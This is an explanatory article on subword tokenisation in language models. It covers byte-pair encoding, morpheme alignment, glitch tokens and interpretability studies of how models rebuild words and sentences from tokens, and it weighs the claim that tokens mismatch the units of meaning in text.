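# Subword tokenisation and the mismatch between tokens and the units of meaning in text

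## What are tokens, and what other units does a text have?

A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues. Before the model processes a sentence, a separate program called the tokeniser cuts it into short pieces called tokens. Each token is an entry in the model's fixed vocabulary, and the model's input and output consist only of tokens. Most current models use subword tokens, each of which is a whole word or part of a word and never crosses a space between words. The usual way to build the vocabulary is byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often, so frequency alone decides what becomes a token.

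People describe the tasks they give language models in terms other than tokens. A good summary keeps a report's main ideas, and following a conversation means knowing who asked what and whether anyone answered. Some researchers think models do such tasks less well than they could because tokens are too large for working with letters and too small for working with ideas. They call this granularity mismatch.

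Mielke, Alyafeai and colleagues explain in *Between words and characters* (2021) that "token" used to mean a stretch of characters between spaces or punctuation marks, which was roughly a word. After smaller pieces improved machine translation and new models needed a vocabulary of fixed size, the term came to include pieces that don't have to resemble words.

Suppose one person says, "I think Jane's train is late." A friend answers, "Anyhow, she's taking her time, because the meeting fell through. Can you pick her up?" The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) shows how the tokeniser of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which has 200,000 tokens, splits words like these. Most words become one token, usually including the preceding space. "Jane's" becomes two, "Jane" and "'s", but "she's" is frequent enough to stay whole. "Anyhow" becomes "Any" and "how" at the start of a sentence,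 but it is a single token in lower case after a space. Punctuation marks are separate tokens. On this pattern, the exchange has 28 tokens.

### Predicting one token at a time

Next-token prediction is the training task in which a model predicts each token from those before it. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, the probability that the model gives to the whole text is a product with one factor per token:

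P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". In the exchange above, one factor is the probability of "up" given all the text through "Can you pick her". Training adjusts the model to raise this product for real text. To generate text, the model picks a token according to its predicted probabilities, appends it and repeats.

The formula holds for pieces of any size because it is a rule of probability. *An Overview of Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the same product for units that may be characters, words or phrases. Choosing text one piece at a time can cause a separate problem, which is easy to confuse with the effects of token size. Suppose a model gives one opening a probability of 0.6 and its best continuation 0.3, and gives another opening 0.4 and its best continuation 0.9. The second text is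 twice as probable as the first (0.36 against 0.18), but a program that always takes the most likely next piece starts with the first. The same problem would arise if each piece were a whole phrase.

At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token in the text. The list initially represents only that token. Layer by layer, the model mixes in information from earlier positions, and it computes the probabilities for the next token from the final list. A hidden state can therefore carry information about more than its own token. The state at "up" in the friend's question could carry information about Jane, the train and the fact that someone is asking a favour.

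ROUGE, a measure that recurs in research on units, scores a summary by its overlap with summaries that people wrote. Lin (2004) introduced it in *ROUGE*, and the four scores in the package count shared words, word sequences and word pairs. A summary can share more words with the human one but match its meaning less closely. If the human summary reads "The meeting fell through", then "The meeting was cancelled" shares two of its four words and means the same, while "The meeting fell short" shares three and means something else.

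Bits per byte measures prediction error. A model that gives the correct next token a probability of one eighth has an error of 3 bits on that token, because one eighth is a half multiplied by itself three times. The score is the total number of bits over a text divided by the text's length in bytes, and lower is better. The exchange is 114 bytes long, not counting the break between the speakers. A model that averaged 4 bits of error on each of the 28 tokens would score 112/114, or about 0.98. If another tokeniser split the same text into 20 tokens, a model using it could average 5.6 bits per token and get the same score.

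*Objective vs. Search* (2026) treats bits per byte as directly comparable across tokenisers, because the number of bytes in a text doesn't depend on the tokeniser. But Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, showed that the choice of vocabulary alone can change the score. They scored untrained models, which spread their guesses evenly over the vocabulary, and on English web text a vocabulary of about 24,000 tokens scored best. Untrained scores differed by 0.88 bits per byte between two released vocabularies of 200,000 tokens, one of ordinary subword tokens and one that also had tokens covering several words. Across 85 trained versions of one network with different tokenisers, bits per byte was only weakly related to results on four benchmarks; the strongest correlation, on school mathematics problems, was −0.30. A better score shows that a model and its tokeniser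 compress text better, but it is poor evidence that the model will summarise better.

### The units in one exchange

The same two turns of talk divide in many other ways.

| Unit | Number | Examples or cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Letter | 88 | J, a, n, e |
| Token | 28 | "Jane" + "'s"; "Any" + "how"; "meeting" |
| Morpheme | 26 | "she" + "'s"; "meet" + "-ing" |
| Word | 21 | "Jane's"; "meeting" |
| Multi-word expression | 3 | "taking her time"; "fell through"; "pick … up" |
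| Elementary discourse unit | 5 | I think / Jane's train is late / Anyhow, she's taking her time / because the meeting fell through / Can you pick her up? |
| Sentence | 3 | One from the first speaker, two from the friend |
| Utterance | 3 | Two statements and a request |
| Turn | 2 | One for each speaker |

A morpheme is the smallest part of a word that carries meaning. The count of 26 treats irregular forms such as "fell" as one morpheme each. The numbers of tokens and morphemes are nearly equal, but the two divide the text differently. "Meeting" is one token but two morphemes, and the split in "Anyhow" falls between two morphemes only because "Any" and "how" are common strings. The meaning of a multi-word expression can belong to several words together, as with "falls through" when a meeting is cancelled. The words may also be separated, as "her" separates "pick" and "up" in "pick her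 up".

An elementary discourse unit (EDU) is a clause or clause-like piece of text that plays one role in the structure of a document. It can be much shorter than a sentence. Jurafsky and Martin show a single sentence about the price of a property divided into five EDUs. A discourse relation is the link between two EDUs, such as cause, contrast or elaboration. In the friend's answer, the relation is "reason", because the failed meeting explains why Jane is taking her time.

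The word "because" marks that link, but a link can also go unmarked. The Penn Discourse TreeBank, a collection of English text in which annotators labelled discourse relations, has roughly 18,000 relations with an explicit signal such as "because" and 16,000 without one. If the friend had said "She's taking her time. The meeting fell through," most listeners would still take the second sentence as the reason for the first. Making tokens larger could not turn that relation into a token, because no stretch of text corresponds to it.

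A turn is everything one speaker says before another speaks. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a later draft of the textbook, give examples of turns as short as "OK" and as long as several sentences. An utterance is a stretch of speech that does one thing, such as asking, promising or informing, and one turn can contain several utterances.

### Larger units have no fixed edges

Several rows of the table depend on a choice of definition. Even the number of words in a sentence can depend on one. English spelling separates words with spaces, but Chinese does not, and Jurafsky and Martin point out that the Chinese for "Yao Ming reaches the finals" has three words under one annotation standard and five under another.

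Sentences are hard to split automatically. Splitting tools "predominantly rely on punctuation marks", according to *Segment Any Text* (2024), and what counts as a sentence boundary varies with the kind of text and the definition in use. *ReGround* (2026), a study of reviewers' comments on scientific papers, needed its own rules because standard splitters made mistakes with lists and with abbreviations such as "Fig." Common splitters also often miss boundaries that have no punctuation, as *Foundations and Evaluations in NLP* (2025) notes. Such boundaries make up 39% of the total in the Arabic collection of *Arabic Sentence Segmentation Across Genres and Punctuation Conditions* (2026), and are common in its poetry and educational texts. Better software would not remove the whole difficulty, because a grammatical sentence can extend across two sentences as the writer punctuated them, as happens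 in the German texts of *GiesKaNe* (2025).

Speech is even harder to divide, and linguists define the utterance in several ways. Heeman, in *Speech Repairs, Intonational Boundaries and Discourse Markers*, found no consensus and listed four criteria in use: grammatical completeness, a single speech act, a single melodic phrase, and a pause at the end. These give different counts for the exchange. Pauses yield two utterances if the friend speaks without a break, speech acts yield three, and melodic phrases yield four if "because the meeting fell through" has its own melody. Elmadany, Abdou and Gheith (2015), in *Turn Segmentation into Utterances for Arabic Spontaneous Dialogues and Instant Messages*, chose the single speech act and divided 3,001 turns from Egyptian customer-service calls and chats into 4,725 utterances by hand. More than a third of the turns held more than one utterance.

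Speakers also take words back. In Heeman's recordings of pairs of people planning railway deliveries, 23% of turns contained at least one repair, such as "you can carry them both on tow both on the same engine". A tokeniser keeps all of these words, including the ones the speaker meant to replace. Researchers disagree about how to define an utterance and where one begins and ends, but Heeman adds that listeners seem untroubled by this. In one experiment, people who heard a word that might end an utterance could tell whether it did, so the unit may be real to listeners.

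An "idea" has no agreed boundary. The friend's answer might hold one idea (Jane needs a lift, but there is no hurry), or three, or one per clause. The most important idea may not be stated in the text. In a telephone call that Jurafsky and Martin analyse, a travel agent asks a client which day in May she wants to travel, and the client replies only that there is a meeting from the 12th to the 15th. The agent has to infer that the client should fly on the 11th. A summary of the call would need that date, but no token or run of tokens in the client's reply states it.

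### The claim of a granularity mismatch

Wyatt, Joshi and Salim (2025) point out in *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation*, a survey of other ways to train language models, that models work on subword tokens, whereas "human reasoning unfolds over ideas, sentences, and discourse structures". They describe the pieces BPE produces as neither natural units of language nor meaningful. In their view, this hurts summarisation and dialogue understanding, which require reasoning over ideas, because the token sequences do not follow the boundaries of meaning.

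Their evidence concerns other problems: "glitch tokens", which are vocabulary entries that appeared too rarely in training and that the model handles strangely; models that miscount the letters in "strawberry" or the words in their own answers; and the poor performance of subword tokenisers on Indian languages. The letter-counting failures are relevant to one half of the claim, that tokens are too large for spelling. The passage cites no experiment to show that tokens being too small leads to weak summaries and weak dialogue understanding, and it doesn't define what an idea is.

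Wyatt and colleagues narrow their own claim by reporting that other researchers have found activity inside models that corresponds to people, places and complex terms several tokens long. The survey concludes that the limit may come from having to express such things one subword at a time. If so, the mismatch would matter more for writing a summary than for following a conversation.

A difference in size between tokens and units of meaning does not by itself prove harm. A reader of English sees the exchange about Jane as 88 letters, which are further from ideas than any subword token, and still understands it by grouping letters into words and words into clauses. A model with many layers could do the same, though experiments are needed to show whether it does. Smaller units do require more computation. The attention step in a standard model relates each position to the others, so its work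 grows roughly with the square of the length. Reading the exchange byte by byte would take 114 positions instead of 28 and about sixteen times the work in that step.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, compared models that use single bytes as units with models that use subwords, training both from scratch at several sizes. With the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the byte models predicted text better and scored higher across 21 standard language tasks. On a test of manipulating the letters and words of a text, the byte model with one billion parameters scored 99.6%, against 76.4% for its subword counterpart. With the same amount of training computation, however, the subword models predicted text better.

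This is evidence against the idea that small pieces must damage understanding, but it does not show that smaller pieces are better. The byte models had a different training recipe and extra components that gave each byte information about its neighbours. They also did more computation per parameter, and most of the gap in prediction closed when Wang and colleagues passed text through the subword models' layers four times. A fair test of the mismatch claim has to vary the units, keep the training text and computation as nearly equal as possible, and score the models on summaries and conversations.

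## How does byte-pair encoding decide where to cut a text?

Byte-pair encoding began as a file compression method, which Philip Gage described in 1994. It finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring bytes in a file, replaces every copy with a single byte that the file doesn't use, and repeats. Mielke and colleagues mention older equivalents, one from 1975 for finding patterns in language and one from 1984 for studying genetic sequences. The method works on any sequence of symbols because it relies only on how often pairs occur.

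Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, applied BPE to machine translation. Models of the time had a fixed vocabulary of 30,000 to 50,000 words and could not produce any other word. Among 100 rare words in their German training text, Sennrich and colleagues found 56 compounds and 21 names, most of which a translator could handle piece by piece. They therefore let BPE merge characters into longer pieces and used those pieces as the vocabulary. This raised BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations, by up to 1.1 points for German and 1.3 for Russian over a system that looked up rare words in a dictionary. They noted that some cuts leave pieces that nobody could translate separately, but their models coped well with words split into more pieces than necessary.

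### From counts to pieces

Building a vocabulary and using it takes five steps.

1. Pretokenisation: a program splits the training text into words, usually at spaces and punctuation, and counts how often each word occurs.
2. Counting: it breaks each word into characters and counts every pair of neighbours, so that a pair in a word that occurs six times counts six times.
3. Merging: it joins the most frequent pair wherever it occurs, adds the new piece to the vocabulary and records the merge in an ordered list.
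4. Stopping: it repeats steps 2 and 3 until the vocabulary reaches a size chosen in advance.
5. Encoding: to cut a new text, the tokeniser splits it into words and characters in the same way and applies the recorded merges in order. It does no new counting, so the frequencies in the new text have no effect.

Sennrich and colleagues ruled out merges across word boundaries for efficiency, since the program can then work through a list of distinct words instead of the whole text. Some newer methods do merge across spaces.

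A short program in their paper runs on a toy text that contains "low" five times, "lower" twice, "newest" six times and "widest" three times. A marker, written as a dot in the tables below, shows where each word ends. The starting vocabulary has eleven entries, the ten letters and the dot.

In the first count, the pair "e s" occurs nine times, six in "newest" and three in "widest". The pairs "s t" and "t ·" also occur nine times, and "w e" comes next with eight. The program breaks ties by taking the pair it met first, so it joins "e" and "s". It then counts again, and "es" followed by "t" occurs nine times.

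| Merge | Pair joined | Count | New piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | e + s | 9 | es |
| 2 | es + t | 9 | est |
| 3 | est + · | 9 | est· |
| 4 | l + o | 7 | lo |
| 5 | lo + w | 7 | low |

The vocabulary now has 16 entries, and the four words look like this:

| Word | Count | At the start | After five merges |
|---|---|---|---|
| low | 5 | l o w · | low · |
| lower | 2 | l o w e r · | low e r · |
| newest | 6 | n e w e s t · | n e w est· |
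| widest | 3 | w i d e s t · | w i d est· |

The word "lowest" does not occur in the toy text. To encode it, the tokeniser starts from "l o w e s t ·". The first three merges turn the ending into "est·", and the other two produce "low". These two pieces are the word's morphemes, and a model that had learned both from other words could make sense of "lowest".

The match with the morphemes is a coincidence that depends on the word counts. If "lower" had occurred four times instead of twice, "w e" would have had a count of ten and been merged first. The first five merges would have been "we", "lo", "st", "st·" and "ne", and "lowest" would have been split into "lo" + "we" + "st·", where "we" crosses the boundary between "low" and "-est".

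The program continues until it has made ten merges, and "newest" is a single piece by the eighth. Frequent words become single pieces in this way, while rare words, including many medical terms, remain in several pieces.

The main alternative to BPE is Unigram, which Taku Kudo introduced in 2018. It works in the opposite direction, starting with far more candidate pieces than it needs, typically a million. It estimates a probability for each piece and repeatedly discards the least useful until the vocabulary is the right size. To cut a word, it chooses the division whose pieces have the highest product of probabilities. If "space" and "ship" each had a probability of 0.001, dividing "spaceship" into those two pieces would score 0.000001, and any division into three pieces of the same probability would score a thousand times less. BPE never compares whole divisions, so an early merge can take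 a letter that a better cut would need. In examples from *MinGram* (Land, 2026), Unigram cuts "spaceship" into "space" and "ship", while BPE cuts it into "sp", "aces" and "hip". But BPE cuts "outspoken" into "out" and "spoken", while Unigram cuts it into "outs", "po" and "ken".

### How often cuts fall between morphemes

*Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) uses a test called MorphScore to measure how well tokens match morphemes. Suppose a tokeniser cuts "books" into "boo", "k" and "s". Precision is the share of the tokeniser's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, here one of two. Recall is the share of morpheme boundaries at which the tokeniser cuts, here one of one. Recall alone would be misleading, because a tokeniser that cut every word into letters would have perfect recall. The table gives scores for the tokenisers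 of two Meta models, Llama 3 and the multilingual XGLM.

| Language | Llama 3, precision | Llama 3, recall | XGLM, precision | XGLM, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greek | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| English | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| French | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.78 |
| Turkish | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.65 |
| Finnish | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Spanish | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
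| German | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.63 | 0.77 |

More than half of Llama 3's cuts in English words fall on a morpheme boundary, but only about one in fourteen does in German. XGLM scores much higher in German, so the language alone doesn't determine the result.

The measure is coarse because it allows each word only one stem, with at most one prefix and one suffix. *MoirfEolas and CríochScore* (2026) relays the criticism that it therefore misses the boundaries between successive suffixes, which are common in Turkish. It also leaves out irregular forms, and languages such as Arabic, where related words differ in the vowels inside a root (*kataba* "he wrote", *kātib* "writer") and no cut could separate the morphemes. Averages over groups of languages can also mislead. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) re-examined an earlier version with 22 languages, whose averages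 had suggested that tokens align better in languages that string many morphemes together, as Turkish does. But English had the second-highest score, and five languages outside that group scored above Turkish.

### Whether better alignment makes better models

Arnett and colleagues compared the alignment scores with published results on seven tasks for models from five families. Alignment explained 2.4% of the variation in results when measured by recall and 0.5% when measured by precision, and the relation was slightly negative. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison cannot show what would happen to one model if only its cuts changed.

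Vemula, Sharma and Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Rethinking Tokenization for Rich Morphology*, ran a more direct test. They trained 72 small models in Telugu, Hindi and English and varied the tokeniser and its vocabulary size while holding the other settings fixed. In some versions Morfessor, a program that finds likely morphemes without human labels, split the words before BPE or Unigram started. These are average scores across the Telugu tasks for models with a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens:

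| Tokeniser | Plain | After Morfessor |
|---|---|---|
| BPE | 64.95 | 67.11 |
| Unigram | 74.83 | 74.09 |

Splitting at likely morphemes raised BPE's score by about two points, while switching to Unigram added almost ten. Plain BPE was barely better than single characters, which scored 64.49. After Vemula and colleagues controlled for the tokenisation method, better alignment with morphemes still went with better results on tasks about sentence structure, such as labelling parts of speech, but not on the others. They could not explain Unigram's lead by alignment, the number of tokens or how evenly the tokens were used. Their statistics cover 18 Telugu tokenisers, and the models had 8.5 million parameters and did not generate text. They warn that the effect on summarisation could be different and larger.

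Nepali allows a cleaner test of the morpheme idea because linguists have described its word forms in detail. The noun *sarkar* ("government") also appears as *sarkarle*, *sarkarko* and *sarkarma*, and BPE can give each its own vocabulary entry. In *Preserving Morphemes*, Shrestha and Pradhan (2026) wrote a program that uses a published grammar to separate stems from endings before ordinary BPE begins. Seven native speakers marked the boundaries in 607 words. Against those marks, plain BPE scored 0.218 and BPE after the grammar program scored 0.859 on F1, which combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. Shrestha and Pradhan acknowledge that much of this gap follows from the design, because the program inserts the boundaries that the test checks for.

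Shrestha and Pradhan then trained models with 17 million parameters on the same text. After one pass, the morpheme-based model had 3.3% fewer bits per byte than the plain BPE model. But its tokeniser produced 16% more tokens, so it had taken 16% more training steps. When both models took the same number of steps, the advantage fell to 1.1%. It was 0.9% with a smaller vocabulary and 1.6% with a larger one. Morfessor, which uses no grammar, did equally well.

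The two Nepali models performed equally well at labelling parts of speech and classifying news. At finding names in text, the morpheme-based model was clearly better only for names containing a word that the task's training data lacked, with an F1 of 0.592 against the other model's 0.529. A crude tokeniser that cut every vowel sign off its consonant scored 0.600 on the same names, so the benefit may come from smaller pieces, whether or not they are morphemes.

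Land's experiment on English, with 20 training runs for each tokeniser, found a similarly small effect. BPE had the worst bits per byte of nine methods but was only 0.22% behind the best. The ranking did not follow how well the methods matched morphemes. Standard Unigram matched them best but came fifth, and two methods that matched them less well than BPE predicted text better.

Even the boundaries between words matter little in some settings. BERT, a model that fills in hidden words rather than writing text, uses a tokeniser that marks whether a piece begins a word or continues one. Gow-Smith, Phelps and colleagues (2024), in *Word Boundary Information Isn't Useful for Encoder Language Models*, removed those marks, so the models received no sign of where words began or ended. The cuts improved. For example, "hyporesponsiveness" was split into "hypo", "respons" and "iveness" instead of six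 pieces.

Removing the word-boundary marks did little harm across 35 models in English and Finnish. On a standard set of English understanding tasks, the largest model without marks scored 83.7 and its counterpart with marks scored 83.1. The models without marks did better on tasks about complex words, mostly at the smaller sizes. At finding English names, they scored 0.7 to 1.2 points lower at the three smaller sizes, but there was no gap at the largest. Supplying the boundary information in seven other ways did not substantially improve the results. These findings apply to models that only read text, because a model that writes English has to put the spaces in the right places.

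These experiments all changed how words were split, and the effects were mostly small apart from Unigram's large lead in Telugu. None of them included tests on summaries or conversations.

### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens, which Wyatt and colleagues cite in support of the mismatch claim, come from a different weakness in the vocabulary. For each token, a model learns an embedding, the list of numbers that the token's hidden state starts from. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), glitch tokens appear too rarely in the training text for their embeddings to become stable.

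BPE's merges can leave vocabulary entries that no longer occur in the training text. After five merges on the toy text, seven of the 16 entries are unused: the letters "l", "o", "s" and "t", and the pieces "es", "est" and "lo", all of which now appear only inside longer pieces. If a user typed "lost" into a model trained on this text, the tokeniser would produce "lo", "s", "t" and the dot, and the first three would never have appeared as tokens in the model's training data. Sennrich and colleagues found the same problem in their own vocabulary, where "safeguar" existed only as a step towards "safeguard".

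The problem can also arise when a tokeniser learns from one collection of text and the model trains on another, as in Land's experiment. There, 172 BPE tokens appeared less than once per ten million tokens of the model's training text, compared with 24 for standard Unigram.

Current models still have many glitch tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every vocabulary entry of ten open models, including Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4. Each model had to repeat the entry, spell it and count its characters, and an entry that failed any of these tests counted as a glitch token. Depending on the model, between 11.9% and 19.5% of the vocabulary failed at least one test, and roughly 7% to 10% failed repetition. Glitch tokens are rare by nature, so they make up a far smaller share of ordinary text. Tang and colleagues also cite user reports of glitches in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5,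 but give no failure rates for them.

A glitch token can make a model misidentify the subject of a text. In one example, a model correctly described "fort awesome" as a library of icons. When the name was written without the space, as the single token "fortawesome", the model described a game about building forts.

Tang and colleagues then left the models unchanged and looked, for each glitch token, for a sequence of other tokens that spelled the same string and that the model handled well. This repaired 85% of the glitch tokens on average. On inputs containing glitch tokens, average accuracy across five models at answering questions, copying text and completing code rose from 45.2% to 67.8%. The experiment confirms that the choice of tokens causes many of these errors.

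It does not support larger units, however. The repair replaces one long token with several shorter ones, whereas the claim about summaries and conversations is that tokens are already too short. A glitch token in a report could spoil a summary by making the model misread a name, but the fault would lie in that one vocabulary entry. A model that read whole sentences as units would meet far more units it had rarely or never seen in training.

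### Counting letters

The best-known tokenisation failure is miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model receives each token as its number in the vocabulary, which does not contain the spelling. If the whole word is one token, the model must have learned its letters from other text. Models do learn a good deal about spelling this way. Mielke and colleagues point to work by Itzhak and Levy, who recovered the spelling of words from models trained on subword tokens.

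Tang and colleagues tested ten current open models. In each, at least 80% of the vocabulary entries passed all three tests, including the character count, and between 2% and 6% failed only the count. Two of the models are versions of Llama 3.1 with the same tokeniser. The share of entries failing only the count was 4.2% for the version with 8 billion parameters and 1.9% for the one with 70 billion, so the larger model had learned more about the characters in the same tokens. These figures don't settle the "strawberry" question, because counting the characters in a single token is easier than finding every "r" in a word made of several.

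Smaller units help models work with letters, as the byte models of Wang and colleagues showed. But trouble with letters is not evidence that tokens are too small for ideas, because understanding how sentences relate to each other rarely depends on spelling. A model needs to know what "because" and "fell through" mean to see that the failed meeting explains why Jane is taking her time, but it can learn those meanings without knowing how many letters are in either expression.

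## Do models rebuild words, sentences and ideas from tokens?

The main objection to the mismatch claim is that tokens are only the format in which a model receives and produces text. Between input and output are dozens of layers whose hidden states could represent words, clauses or topics regardless of where the tokeniser split the text. Wyatt and colleagues accept that representations of these larger units exist, so the open questions are how large the units get and what resources a model uses to build them.

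Researchers look for representations of words, sentences and ideas with probes and interventions. A probe is a small program that learns to read some property, such as the previous token or the topic, from a model's hidden states. In an intervention, researchers change a hidden state while the model runs and observe the output. A successful probe shows that the information is in the hidden states, but an intervention is needed to show that the model uses it.

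### Split words

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) studied words that the tokeniser splits, mainly using the version of Meta's Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers. They took 10,000 English words of two to four tokens and made nonwords by shuffling their tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. They then used a simple classifier to distinguish the words from the nonwords, based on the hidden state at the last token. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% at layer 13. At the second-to-last token it reached only 61%, so the difference appears when the word is complete.

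They also split words that normally have their own token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and looked for the vocabulary entry closest to the hidden state at the last piece. At layer 15, the closest entry was the original word in more than 80% of cases. For misspelt words, it was the correctly spelt word about 40% of the time.

For words with no vocabulary entry, Kaplan and colleagues copied the last token's hidden state into the place of X in the prompt "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)". With states from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a state as input. For 22.6% of the words, no layer's state worked.

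Models seem to fuse the pieces of a word in two stages. In the first two or three layers, the last piece draws heavily on the earlier ones through attention. Attention to those pieces then falls by up to 90%, and the feed-forward steps, which process each position separately, add a representation close to that of the whole word. Kaplan and colleagues removed these additions, which occur in about 5% of the layers, from words split like "eating" into "eat" and "ing". The share of words they could recover fell from 85% to 18%, while removing the same number of additions at random had little effect.

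To check whether the model needs the fused word, they asked it for the capitals of countries:

| Form of the country's name | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| One token | 95% |
| Cut into two tokens | 88% |
| Cut in two, random additions removed | 74% |
| Cut in two, whole-word additions removed | 41% |

The drop to 41% is good evidence that the model uses the fused word and does not merely contain it.

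Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024), in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, found a trace of the same process in Llama 2 and Llama 3. Llama 2's tokeniser splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means anything useful. They trained linear probes, which compute weighted sums of the numbers in a hidden state, to identify the current token and its neighbours. At the last token of a split word, or of a name such as "Star Wars", the probes quickly reached a point in the early layers where they could no longer identify that token and the ones before it. This did not happen at other tokens. The paper calls the effect erasure.

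They turned it into a score for any run of n tokens, from position p to position q:

ψ = [δ(q, 0) + Σ ± δ(t, i)] / (1 + 2n)

Here δ(t, i) is the drop, between layer 1 and layer 9, in the probability that a probe at position t gives to the correct token i places away. The sum covers the tokens one and two places before each position t in the run. Drops for tokens inside the run are added, and drops for tokens outside it are subtracted. For example, if the probability for "Any" + "how" falls by 0.8 for "how" itself, by 0.7 for "Any" as read from "how", and by 0.1 for each of the three readings of tokens outside the word, the score is (0.8 + 0.7 − 0.3)/5 = 0.24.

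In a passage about the pianist Thelonious Monk, "dramatic" scored 0.582 and the meaningless sequence ", and fast whole" scored 0.016. But the score finds little of a model's internal vocabulary. It recovered under 2% of the split words in the test documents for Llama 2, and about 0.1% for Llama 3. Fewer than half of the items it found for Llama 2 in Wikipedia articles were split words or names. Some of the items it found for Llama 3 were longer, such as "thank you for your understanding", which Feucht and colleagues suggest is because Llama 3's vocabulary is four times as large and already contains more whole words. They also point out that nobody has a correct list to compare the results with.

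Information about a word's tokens survives erasure, probably in a form that a linear probe cannot read. Kaplan and colleagues got Llama 2 to write out a word's tokens from its fused state in layers where the linear probes of Feucht and colleagues had begun to fail.

### Looking ahead from one hidden state

A hidden state can also carry information about text that the model has not yet written. Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Future Lens* using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. GPT-J continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". They copied the hidden state at "in" into the last position of an unrelated prompt, such as "Please, tell me something about", and checked whether the model still produced "New", then "York". They also replaced the prompt's words with ten lists of numbers, adjusted to draw out as much of this information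 as possible.

With this learned prompt and a state from the middle layers, the model correctly predicted the token after next just over 48% of the time. Linear probes were correct about a quarter of the time, and a table listing the token that most often follows each token was correct 20.1% of the time.

Wyatt and colleagues cite the result as proof that models build multi-step plans, which is more than the experiment shows. The altered run received the real tokens in between, so "New" was already in its input when it had to produce "York". Pal and colleagues also tested only places where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly. Accuracy was 26% where the model had been unsure of that token and 95% where it had been nearly certain. Accuracy on names of several tokens was no higher than average, at 44%, so fixed names do not seem to explain the success. GPT-J learned only to predict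 the next token, whereas some newer methods train models to predict several at once.

A hidden state can also contain information about later text by accident. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) describes an existing distinction between "pre-caching", where the model computes something early because later positions will need it, and "breadcrumbs", where information that helps with the next token happens to help with later ones too. For example, anything about New York that a model retrieves to write "New" will also help it write "York", and a probe that finds this information cannot show whether it was pre-cached or is a breadcrumb.

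Pochinkov and colleagues describe two more limits of probes. A powerful probe may infer the answer from related clues. For example, a probe trained to predict what comes next might output "meeting point" for the exchange about Jane because requests for lifts usually lead to one, even if the model had not yet determined the next topic. A probe's failure is also weak evidence that the information is missing, because it may be there in another form, as with erased tokens.

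Interventions can push a hidden state to values that never occur in normal use, and the model's response is then weak evidence of how it normally works. Interventions are most convincing when a small, specific change has the predicted effect and a random change of the same size does not, as in the test with capitals.

### Sentences and the marks that end them

Some patterns inside models respond to the ends of sentences. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2026), in *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models*, sorted 36,864 features from one layer of SmolLM2, a small open model. A feature is a pattern found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rebuild the model's internal numbers from a few active patterns at a time. One feature responds to full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences, and another to a wider range of boundary markers. GPT-5 mini wrote these descriptions from the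 16 passages that activated each feature most. Marcílio-Jr and Eler did not test what the features do, and a feature that responds to a full stop may indicate only that the mark is present.

There is better evidence that punctuation can hold part of the meaning of the words before it. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) studied GPT-2 and Pythia models with fewer than 3 billion parameters. They found a single direction in the hidden states that tracks sentiment, meaning that a weighted sum of the hidden-state values is high for positive text and low for negative text. The models also stored the sentiment of earlier words at neutral positions, such as commas, full stops and the word "movie", and used it from there.

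Removing this direction everywhere reduced the models' above-chance accuracy at judging film reviews by 76%. Removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%, nearly half the full effect, although a comma has no sentiment of its own. Tigges and colleagues conclude that models can summarise a clause or sentence at one position. But they measured only sentiment, a single property running from good to bad, which is much less than the content of a clause such as "because the meeting fell through".

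In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text a single token's hidden states contain. They trained a copy of each model to rebuild that text from those states alone. In all the OPT, Phi and Llama models they examined, the reconstructions were best from punctuation and words such as "the", and worst from nouns.

Razzhigaev and colleagues deleted punctuation from test questions. Four models lost 0.7 to 1.4 percentage points on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, and 2.9 to 5.1 points on BABILong, where the relevant facts are scattered through a long text. The researchers take this as a sign that models store context in punctuation tokens. But text without punctuation is also harder to parse and unlike what the models saw in training, which could cause the same losses.

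Changing only the hidden states, and not the text, avoids that problem. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models to answer questions such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?" They set the hidden states of full stops and question marks to zero in one test, and those of all other tokens to zero in another. In five of the 12 layers of GPT-2 small, the punctuation's hidden states were both necessary and sufficient for a good answer. The same was true of one of the 24 layers in a DeepSeek model and of none in Gemma. The GPT-2 result partly reflects position, because the question mark ends the prompt, where the model has to produce its answer.

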